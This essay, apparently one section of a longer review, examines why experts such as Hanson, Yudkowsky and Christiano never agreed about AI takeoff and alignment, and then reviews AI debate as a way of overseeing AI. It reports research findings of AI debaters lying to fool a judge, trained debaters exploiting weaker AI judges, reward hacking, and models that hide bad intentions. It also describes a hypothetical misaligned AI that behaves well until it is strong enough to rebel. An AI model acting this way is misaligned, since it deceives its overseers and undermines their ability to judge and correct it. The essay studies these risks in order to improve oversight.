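Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, explain the proof with two witnesses, John and Mary, who see a car speed away. Suppose it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is six years old and Mary thinks it is three. Consider every possible situation in which these two estimates would be common knowledge. John may have had a clear view in one and know a lot about cars in another, but he estimates six years in all of them. So if he knew only that he was in one of these situations, he would still estimate six, and Mary would likewise still estimate three. But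 they would then have the same information, and people with common priors and the same information must give the same estimate, so the supposed disagreement is impossible.

Later researchers weakened most of Aumann's assumptions. John and Mary don't have to be certain that the other is honest, since a small doubt permits only a small disagreement, and they don't have to reason perfectly. The theory also implies that Mary can never predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. If she could, he would be failing to use what her estimate told him. In real arguments, people make this prediction easily. A reader of the 2021 logs, for example, would have expected Ngo's next message to be less gloomy than Yudkowsky's.

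Common priors are the one assumption that researchers cannot relax without losing Aumann's agreement result, and it does not hold in the AI debates. A prior in Aumann's sense covers every possible state of the world, including what evidence people would see if each theory were true. Two people with different priors can share all their evidence, trust each other completely and still disagree.

Even common priors may not be enough for agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual case for assuming common priors shows only that rational people start from the same prior, not that they know what it is.

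Cowen and Hanson asked where different priors could come from. Human DNA is far too short to encode an opinion on every subject, but it could encode a general belief that one reasons better than others. Combined with the accidents of how people first encounter each topic, this belief would give them endless things to disagree about. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this kind of self-flattery in others, so Cowen and Hanson concluded that typical disagreements are dishonest, in the sense that people break the standards of reasoning they hold others to.

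Four years later Hanson was arguing with Yudkowsky, whom he and Cowen had thanked in the paper for his comments. Both men knew the theorem well and used it against each other. In one of his last posts Hanson asked what Yudkowsky knew that the rest of the field didn't and, if he had such clues, why he couldn't share them. Yudkowsky's post on the mechanics of disagreement listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, he has clearly not taken mine into account, or he clearly trusts himself too much. Yudkowsky pointed out that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson replied that if you knew your opponent would keep disagreeing only for one of these reasons, you would take his persistence as a sign that he had one, and back down.

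Neither debater backed down, because each discounted the other's judgment. In the coin example from that post, one observer has evidence favouring heads by 4 to 1. A second observer hears this and still puts the probability of heads at 25 percent. If the second observer trusts the first only enough to count the evidence as 2 to 1, the second's own evidence must favour tails by 6 to 1. The first observer can work this out, but still believes the 4 to 1 evidence deserves its full weight, and so arrives at odds of 4 to 6, or 40 percent. They now disagree by 15 points, although each understands how the other got there.

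Yudkowsky had written earlier in 2008 that he could not promise to enter a room with Hanson and stay until they agreed about the future of AI, because he did not trust Hanson that much. He did once settle a disagreement in the spirit of Aumann's agreement theorem. After sharing a taxi, he and Nick Bostrom found an extra $20 note, and each thought it was probably the other's. Bostrom gave a 15 percent chance that it was his own and Yudkowsky gave 20 percent, so they split the money in that proportion, $8.57 to $11.43. They needed only one exchange of numbers, but they had no competing theories about the note, as Yudkowsky and Hanson had about AI.

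### Different starting points

Hanson and Yudkowsky also began from different ideas of what would be surprising. Yudkowsky argued that an AI which improved itself explosively would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential computing steps or more than 10¹⁹. A processor running at two billion steps a second would take about a week for the smaller number and more than a century for the larger. He thought the range between them was a narrow target because it covers only four of the roughly 61 powers of ten between the shortest physically meaningful time and the age of the universe, or about 7 percent. Hanson started from economic history, which suggested a transition lasting several years, well inside the range that Yudkowsky considered unlikely. Yudkowsky called this version of his argument naive, but it shows how a choice of scale can decide which side has to produce evidence.

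The 2023 study of experts and forecasters is the best support for this explanation, because the two sides in it disagreed about whether extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim.

Different first guesses cannot explain all of the disagreement, though. If two people agree on how strongly each new fact favours one theory over another, every fact multiplies their odds by the same amount, so the gap between them, measured in bits, stays the same. Hanson and Yudkowsky were three or four bits apart in 2008. Readers now place one man at roughly 99 to 1 on AI doom and the other at roughly 1 to 99, a gap of more than 13 bits. Part of that change comes from comparing different questions, since the 2008 figures were for a sudden takeoff. To account for the rest, they must have disagreed about what the events in between meant.

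### When the same evidence moves only one person

Suppose Ruth and Tom both observe that current AI models behave well. Ruth had given AI disaster a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that models would behave this well if no disaster were coming, and a 45 percent chance if one were. Good behaviour is half as likely if disaster is coming, so her odds halve to 1 to 8, or 11 percent.

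Tom gives disaster an 80 percent chance. He thinks an AI with the wrong goals will behave well until it is much stronger, because it gains nothing by rebelling while people can easily stop it. He expected good behaviour with 90 percent probability whether or not disaster was coming, so seeing it does not change his estimate.

The two debaters' odds differed by a factor of 16 (four bits) before they looked at the evidence and by a factor of 32 (five bits) afterwards, even though neither had made a mistake.

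Tom cannot count the models' good behaviour in favour of his theory, since Ruth also expected it. Under his theory, he cannot treat bad behaviour as a warning either. If the models had behaved badly, Ruth's odds would have risen five and a half times, bringing her probability to about 58 percent, while Tom would have had to stay at 80. If bad behaviour would have made him more worried, the good behaviour should make him less worried. An outsider can test for this inconsistency by asking both people to state what they expect before the evidence comes in, as Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to do.

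Real participants hold views close to both of these. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* puts the chance of doom at about 5 percent, partly because it expects advances in AI ability to keep working with existing alignment methods, as most have so far. At the other extreme, some people think that aligning a weaker system gives no information about aligning AGI. *Disagreements about Alignment* describes a spectrum between these positions, and suggests that disagreement over where to stand on it may be the biggest barrier to a common understanding in the field. People on that spectrum can say exactly what they disagree about, but they cannot test it without stronger systems.

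This is the most convincing explanation for the lack of agreed tests in the table. The 2025 joint statement supports it best, because both sides expected 2029 to look ordinary and so could learn little if it did. The 2021 argument over chimpanzees and human brains is the best evidence against it, because the debaters found a possible early observation and dropped it. This suggests that the shortage of tests was partly due to a lack of effort.

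### What 493 podcast episodes contain

Another explanation is that the two sides use different concepts and so cannot state a shared crux. This fits the 2008 debate best. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like people but cost less. He wanted to know what would happen when someone opened a box and made the brain inside bigger, faster or better designed. Hanson answered that his models already included such upgrades, as mind parts that an AI could buy and sell, and that the value of those parts was what they had been debating all along. Yudkowsky thought the models left out something that Hanson considered one of their ordinary variables. Hanson then tried to describe the deeper contrast between their views as one between a dry history of competition and a saga about a few geniuses who create a god. Yudkowsky replied that this did not represent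 his views "even poorly".

To find out how common such mismatches are, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI in 493 episodes between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and to label every premise as a claim about current facts, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. Two models did each task separately and a third combined their answers. Speakers often leave premises out, so the models also filled in any that an argument needed to make sense. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise.

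The researchers then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones from different speakers, making 9,182 pairs. In 82 percent of them, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The researchers used models to find the clashing premises in these pairs and pick out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. The table compares what the arguments consisted of with what the root disagreements were about. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four.

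| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements were about causal claims and forecasts. One pair was Yann LeCun, who argued against the motion at the Munk Debate, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make failures recoverable, and whether past experience with countermeasures is a guide when there is no second chance.

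Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in arguments about jobs, where forecasts alone made up nearly half of the root disagreements. Arguments about AI companions depended more on values and on what counts as a real relationship, but that sample was too small to be sure of this.

These results count against the idea that the sides mainly disagree about values. They also fit the disagreement between Ruth and Tom, who agree about how current models behave but disagree about what causes it and what comes next. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the sides use different concepts. The models recorded a disagreement only when two speakers made incompatible claims about the same proposition, so they could easily miss disagreements between people who divide up the subject differently. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but a language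 model made the final decision about where any two speakers disagreed. Podcast guests also speak to an interviewer, and a conversation with an actual opponent might have cleared up some of these disagreements or exposed others.

The 2023 study is a better test of whether debaters disagreed because they used different concepts, and its results count against that explanation. The participants worked from written definitions, assigned probabilities to the same questions and could mostly list each other's arguments, yet their probabilities stayed nearly eight bits apart.

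### Strong views and reputations

Organisers invite people to debate because they hold strong views, and such people may be the least likely to change their minds. The 2023 study had this problem, since its sceptics had already kept their views through months of discussion. Public debaters also have reputations to protect. Many academics told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, destroy their identity or leave them paralysed by self-doubt.

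Participants in the 2023 study changed their views very little, even though the researchers reported them under invented names such as Riley and Blake. Because conceding a point would have done little harm to their public reputations, fear of that harm could not explain the result, though selection could.

Christiano is a counterexample to both parts. He has argued for a gradual takeoff under his own name since 2018 and is probably the view's best-known defender. But he doubled his forecast for the Olympiad after looking at old papers, crossed out a claim when Shah doubted it, and reportedly cut his probability of a slow takeoff from about two thirds to 40 percent. His case shows that someone with a strong view and a reputation can revise their views when the question is specific enough.

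### No judge, no fixed question, too little time

In December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to appointing a referee to decide whose growth model relied on better-tested assumptions. Yudkowsky proposed James Miller, the economist who had written a guest post. Hanson doubted that Miller had done much research on growth and suggested his own colleague Garrett Jones, who turned out to have read Hanson's growth paper and liked it. Yudkowsky had just said that he would not put forward an expert whose opinions he already knew, but he agreed to an emailed reply. Even if Jones had ruled on how well tested the assumptions were, Hanson and Yudkowsky would still have disagreed about whether an economist's experience with human workers was relevant.

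The Munk Debate is the clearest case of a bad format, since the speakers had one evening and kept changing the question. The 2023 study had a fixed question, moderators and eight weeks, and the essay contest had judges, but neither produced much agreement. No one has yet had expert judges hear the main debaters argue one fixed question for as long as they need.

Some readers of the 2021 conversations thought the debaters had neglected a better method. One called it a waste that nobody had systematically used techniques such as double crux, which might have given readers a short, precise account of the disagreement. Double crux is an exercise taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in Berkeley. Two people look for a claim they disagree about, where whoever turned out to be wrong would change sides on the main question. They then argue about that claim instead.

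The complaint is fair about the 2021 debates. Ngo, Cotra and Soares all looked for cruxes, and Cotra came close to finding one, but Yudkowsky and his opponents spent most of their time answering each other's latest point. The 2023 study, in which pairs from opposite sides searched for cruxes, came closest to a proper test of that approach, and even its best question was expected to close little of the gap between the two sides. A more ambitious test might do better, because the study's participants were not the main public debaters and most of its questions had to resolve by 2030.

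A debate may also have no single crux, because one side's conclusion can rest on several arguments, any one of which would be enough. In 2008 Yudkowsky summarized his case for a sudden takeoff in several short arguments, including that chips would improve faster if computers did the research, and that a small change to a chimpanzee brain had produced enormous power. He noted that a sudden takeoff could happen even if only one of them was right. If there are three such arguments, each with an independent 50 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 87.5 percent. Completely refuting one lowers that chance only to 75 percent, a change of about 1.2 bits in log odds.

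Hanson does the opposite and multiplies the probabilities of his seven or so conditions. If each is 50 percent likely and he becomes certain of one, his overall estimate only doubles, from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. So each man could concede one question entirely and barely change his view on the main one. They would need to resolve several questions, and double crux could still help by showing which ones.

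*Disagreements about Alignment* proposes conferences at which researchers examine the assumptions behind their work, but says they might end in impasse and frustration. A similar workshop led to the 2025 joint statement, and it avoided an impasse mainly because the participants' strong disagreements were not about the near future.

### Physics and philosophy

Physicists have settled disputes as deep as this one. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives the replacement of classical by quantum mechanics as its example of how science normally does so. Classical theory gave wrong predictions for the light that hot objects emit and for the electrons that light knocks out of metal, and quantum theory gave right ones. Individual physicists could still be stubborn. Robert Millikan spent about ten years testing Einstein's equation for the second effect, expecting it to fail. He reported in 1916 that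 it held, and the equation was no longer in dispute, although he still doubted Einstein's explanation.

Physicists have not reached the same kind of agreement about what quantum mechanics means. They have argued since the 1920s over what happens in a measurement. One early answer was that measuring makes a single outcome happen. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed instead that all the outcomes happen, in separate branches of the world. The leading answers predict the same results for almost every experiment now possible. Physicists with the same training agreed only where experiments could separate the theories, which is good evidence that the availability of decisive observations matters more for reaching agreement than the debaters' manners or methods.

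Philosophers have long lacked such observations too, and some may be slow to learn from one another. After attending a philosophy conference, a blogger at Econlib complained that few philosophers gave any weight to disagreement from other clever, well-informed people. He also thought they counted every valid argument for a claim as support for it, even when the argument was weaker than they should have expected. These are one visitor's impressions. His criticisms would mostly not apply to the AI debaters, who discussed Aumann's theorem, stated probabilities and made bets. These habits did not bring them to agreement, which is another reason to doubt that poor habits were the main obstacle.

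Events will eventually test the rival views about takeoff and alignment, unlike those about the meaning of quantum mechanics. But the debaters can't rerun those events, whereas Millikan could repeat his test of Einstein's photoelectric equation as often as he liked. If people have to align the first dangerous system correctly on the first try, as Yudkowsky argues and Christiano partly accepts, the attempt to align that system will be the experiment that decides between the theories.

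## How much human debates reveal about AI debate

Experts argued about alignment strategy for years without settling it. AI systems debating the same questions before a human judge may not settle them either, but AI debate differs from the human debates in several ways, and some of those differences remove obstacles that kept people from agreeing.

### What changes when the debaters are AI systems

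AI debaters don't need to agree, so a debate between them could succeed even if they ended as far apart as Hanson and Yudkowsky did. Their reputations and starting assumptions would also matter much less, since each argues the side it is assigned. But the difficulty of judging human debates also applies to AI debate. Informed readers could rarely tell who was right about takeoff or alignment difficulty, though only two groups of judges gave formal verdicts.

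Rewarding debaters for winning also has a drawback, since they can win by fooling the judge. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how easily this drawback can outweigh the benefit. In the model, a question has two possible answers, and the debaters know which is true. They announce their answers in turn, then each presents evidence for its own. Each wants the judge to choose its answer and, other things being equal, would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

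The judge in this model adds up evidence without asking why a debater selected it. If the truth is slightly easier to support, two debaters will both tell it, because a lone liar would lose to an honest opponent. With three debaters, all of them lie, because two liars can produce enough evidence to outweigh one honest debater. If the falsehood is slightly easier to support, two debaters will both choose it, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to be right. A careful person might do better than this judge, but the model shows that competition alone doesn't favour the truth.

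AI debaters can be copies of one system, so each can know everything the other knows. In 2021 Ngo could not answer the part of Yudkowsky's case that Yudkowsky withheld. A copy of Yudkowsky on the other side could have stated that part and pointed out its weaknesses. This is an advantage of AI debate, but copies also share blind spots, and the judge won't hear a consideration that neither copy thinks of. It took a third person, Carl Shulman, to change Yudkowsky's mind about controlling chips.

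An AI debate protocol can also enforce rules that the human debates lacked. The organisers can fix the question, make each debater commit to an answer at every step, and put the same question to a frozen copy of a debater to see whether its position has shifted. These rules would have prevented many of the misunderstandings in the human debates, but they settle the main question only if its answer follows from the answers to the smaller questions, as it does when debaters count primes.

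AI systems can argue a question thousands of times, with the sides swapped and with different judges. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, and on questions with known answers it lets researchers measure how often a given kind of judge is right. But it does not cancel mistakes that most judges share, the problem Yudkowsky raised with Irving, and it gives the debaters thousands of chances to learn what those mistakes are.

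In AI debate, the judge is still a person with limited time and existing opinions, and strategy questions still have no known answer to check the verdict against. So the differences between AI and human debate remove several causes of stalemate between debaters, but they help the judge only if debate makes judges more accurate. Researchers have tested directly whether it does, mostly on much easier questions.

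### Experiments with known answers

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues began in 2018 with images of handwritten digits and a judge that was a small program shown only a few pixels of each image. From six random pixels, it identified the digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two AI debaters that could see the whole image each claimed a different digit and took turns revealing pixels, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

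Later researchers tested whether this works with arguments in ordinary language. Julian Michael, who ran some of the experiments, describes the usual method in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read. They argue for different answers to a question about it, and can quote passages that the judge knows are genuine. If debate works, the judge should do nearly as well as someone who has read the story. Researchers compare this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for the ordinary way of training AI on human approval, where no one argues against the AI's answer.

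Early attempts in 2022 used short debates and did not help judges. In 2023 Michael and his colleagues hired members of New York University's debate team, and judges chose correctly 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. The judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging because developers would need that pattern to hold as AI systems improve.

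But in these experiments the debaters could read the story, and the judge learned facts from their quotations. Debaters arguing about takeoff speeds have no hidden text to quote. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate without that advantage, on questions in subjects such as science and mathematics, and judges no longer reliably did better with a debate than by answering on their own. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and cites a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

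Researchers have also studied what happens when developers train debaters to win, rather than only telling them to argue. In a 2024 study, training debaters by self-play made judges more accurate. In 2026, one group trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as judge. The model's answers improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found the same year that training by debate reduced reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Rewarding debaters for winning has therefore both improved results and led debaters to exploit judges, and it is not clear which effect grows faster as debaters improve.

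### Judges who already have an opinion

Funders and regulators usually have views about AI before they hear a debate about it. Two recent studies tested judges who came with opinions.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In each session, a participant answered, questioned either two AI debaters or one AI consultant over three rounds, and answered again. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

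Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Much of debate's benefit came from helping judges who were already right keep their answers. When a consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started with the correct answer, the judge gave up that answer about half the time. Judges who accepted the consensus switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 percent of debates.

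After a debate, judges corrected a third of the wrong answers they had given with at least 70 percent confidence, compared with 42 percent after a consultancy, though the difference may be due to chance. The sceptical group ended 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though this may also be due to chance. Each person judged several claims, so the sessions provide less evidence than 448 separate judges would have.

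In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported a larger experiment with 507 people, most of whom judged one debate each. They chose ten little-known scientific and technical subjects and wrote a true and a false general belief about each, then ten pairs of specific claims that followed from those beliefs. For example, someone who thinks no supersonic airliner ever existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when in fact it limited an existing market. About half the judges began with the false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific claims, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

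People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, and people who talked to a consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The first result is statistically significant but easy to overrate. Debate readers went from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50 percent, and random guessing would get 53 or more right about 9 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger when we add the people who read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a group. Together, the two groups were right 61.3 percent of the time, which is hard to attribute to luck in a sample of about 220.

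The researchers also combined the answers of several judges, giving more weight to the confident ones, and accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. Answers given with at least 75 percent confidence were right 74 percent of the time, so a developer could discard the less confident ones.

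The same study tested AI systems as judges. People can't judge enough debates to train a large model, so developers would probably train an AI to imitate human judges and have it do most of the judging. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
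| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold the true general belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold the false general belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |

The drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in the third row could be chance, but Gemma's could not. The last two rows are the most worrying for anyone who hopes debate corrects prejudice, because both groups ended closer to their initial belief. The researchers warn that these judges may just have been following their instructions. They also think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these AI judges probably knew most of the facts already.

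Panels of AI judges made the kind of shared mistakes that Yudkowsky worries about. In panels of three copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong switched to the right one only 17.7 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personalities, right judges switched 18.7 percent of the time and wrong judges 25.8 percent. Increasing panels from three judges to seven did not make them significantly more accurate, which is what one would expect if the judges' mistakes were correlated.

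Neither study shows what would happen with a contested question of strategy. The public disagreed about COVID-19, but experts had already settled the claims that Rahman and colleagues used. Every question in both experiments had one true answer and one false one, and someone knew which was true. In a dispute over how to prepare for takeoff, specialists disagree, every option on offer may be wrong, and the best available answer may be a probability. Both studies also show how people do when judging able debaters that were not trained to beat them.

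### Research that argument alone must judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can check it. Some work succeeds if it improves a number, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but experiments and mathematics eventually correct its mistakes. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue, and they have been much slower to agree.

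His distinction depends on how people can check the work, not on how original it is. Einstein's relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research by this definition because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Much alignment research is also empirical. For example, researchers can test whether penalising an AI for writing down bad intentions removes the bad behaviour or only hides it. Conceptual alignment research includes describing threats that no existing system poses, planning overall strategy and arguing that a future system will be safe.

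Developers have already begun to automate the empirical kind. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to make a model less deceptive on safety tests without making it less capable. Their best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. Test scores determined the ranking, so nobody had to judge an argument, but people still have to judge whether a better score means a more honest system.

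On Carlsmith's account, a judge who suspects a mistake in a debate between AI systems about a completed experiment can ask for another experiment, but a debate about whether to delay AI development would have no such outside check. He is unsure how much debate can extend what a judge is able to evaluate, even on technical subjects. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory by listening to AIs argue about it.

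He suggests automating empirical research first and using it to learn which forms of oversight work on conceptual questions. Philosophers disagree about the big questions but often agree on whether a particular objection is strong, so researchers could test whether judges recognize strong objections. They could plant a subtle mistake in a philosophical argument, find people who miss it, and see whether a debate helps them notice it. They could also ask about events after an AI's training ended, or build a simulated society and see whether judges can predict what happens in it.

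One reader of the essay raised a problem that such tests would not solve. A person can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing an important idea, but has nothing specific to check when the AI says that nothing is missing. A second debater helps because it wins by finding the missing idea. But a second copy of the same system may miss it too, so an unchallenged plan could be sound or could have a flaw that neither copy can find. A manager could therefore rely on debate more when a debater finds a specific flaw than when neither finds one.

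### Adding up answers that depend on each other

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote with three colleagues at the AI Security Institute in May 2026, is more pessimistic. It describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. Its example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether until experiments and relativity forced them to give it up. Like Christiano in 2022, the team fears that alignment researchers won't be able to correct such mistakes by trial and error.

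The team's list of these tasks includes steering a body of research and dividing resources between its parts. Karnofsky and MIRI's leaders met to discuss that in 2013, and it is most of what people mean by alignment strategy. So on the team's analysis, human approval is a poor guide to strategy.

The team thinks debate could still be worth using if each of the smaller questions it produces is easier to judge than the original. But combining the answers is a separate difficulty. In the example of counting primes, each part is either true or false, and if all the parts are true, the whole must be true. For a strategy, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another.

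Suppose a plan works only if takeoff is gradual, laboratories cooperate, governments enforce the rules and weaker AIs behave much like stronger ones. After a debate on each condition, the judge correctly concludes that each is 80 percent likely. If the conditions are independent, the plan has a 41 percent chance of working (0.8⁴). If they tend to hold or fail together, because they all depend on how fast takeoff is, the chance could be as high as 80 percent. If they tend to fail in different circumstances, it could be as low as 20 percent. The judge can therefore be right about all four conditions and still not know whether to back the plan. Hanson and Shapira had the same difficulty with Hanson's seven conditions in 2024.

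The debaters could argue about how the conditions are related, but this is another fuzzy question, and there may be a great many of these relationships. Safety engineers use diagrams to record which pieces of evidence depend on which. The team thinks methods like these may help, but doesn't claim that anyone has built them into a debate.

Knowing the facts also would not settle every question of strategy. In his talk, Michael rejects the argument that an AI that always tells the truth could simply tell people the right thing to do. Two officials might agree that a two-year delay would halve the risk of catastrophe and also postpone treatments that would save many lives, and still choose differently. A judge can use shared standards of evidence for the facts, but Michael points out that people differ in what they value, often fail to say what they want, and may want something else after thinking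 about it. He knows of no training signal that accounts for these problems. Debate could at best show the officials which part of their disagreement is about facts.

### A trial with human researchers

These experiments used AI or skilled human debaters on questions with correct answers, while alignment researchers argued about strategy without a protocol or a judge. Researchers could try a debate protocol on strategy questions without using any AI. The reader who regretted that nobody had used double crux in the 2021 conversations also proposed that alignment researchers play Christiano's debate game themselves, and asked what might go wrong.

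The organisers could choose a question such as whether a funder should spend its next $10 million on experiments with current systems or on preparing for a sudden takeoff. They would assign two researchers to opposite sides by tossing a coin, and give both the same documents. Each would have to commit to short numbered claims and answer questions about any of them. The judges would know the field but not have taken a public side, and they would write down their probabilities before and after the debate. Other pairs and judges would then repeat the debate with the sides swapped, and a comparison group would hear from only one adviser.

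Nobody knows the right answer to the funder's question, but the organisers could still see whether judges who began far apart ended closer together, and whether they named the same claim as decisive. If the same researcher kept winning whichever side they argued, the verdicts would reflect skill at debate. To test whether the judges could recognise the truth, the organisers would have to mix in questions with known answers, including some of Carlsmith's arguments with planted mistakes. They would need around 85 independent verdicts to have a good chance of distinguishing a judge who is right 65 percent of the time from one who is guessing.

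Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Barnes's debates at OpenAI used the protocol but were about physics, the 2023 study had no judge, and speakers in the Munk Debate were able to change the question.

If the judges in such a trial stayed as divided as readers of the 2021 conversations were, that would be good evidence against using today's AI systems to debate strategy, because few of those systems would know more about it than the researchers did. More capable systems might still find arguments that the researchers had missed. A good result would be harder to interpret, because the researchers would have had a few days to prepare, while an AI debater could have practised against the same kind of judge thousands of times.
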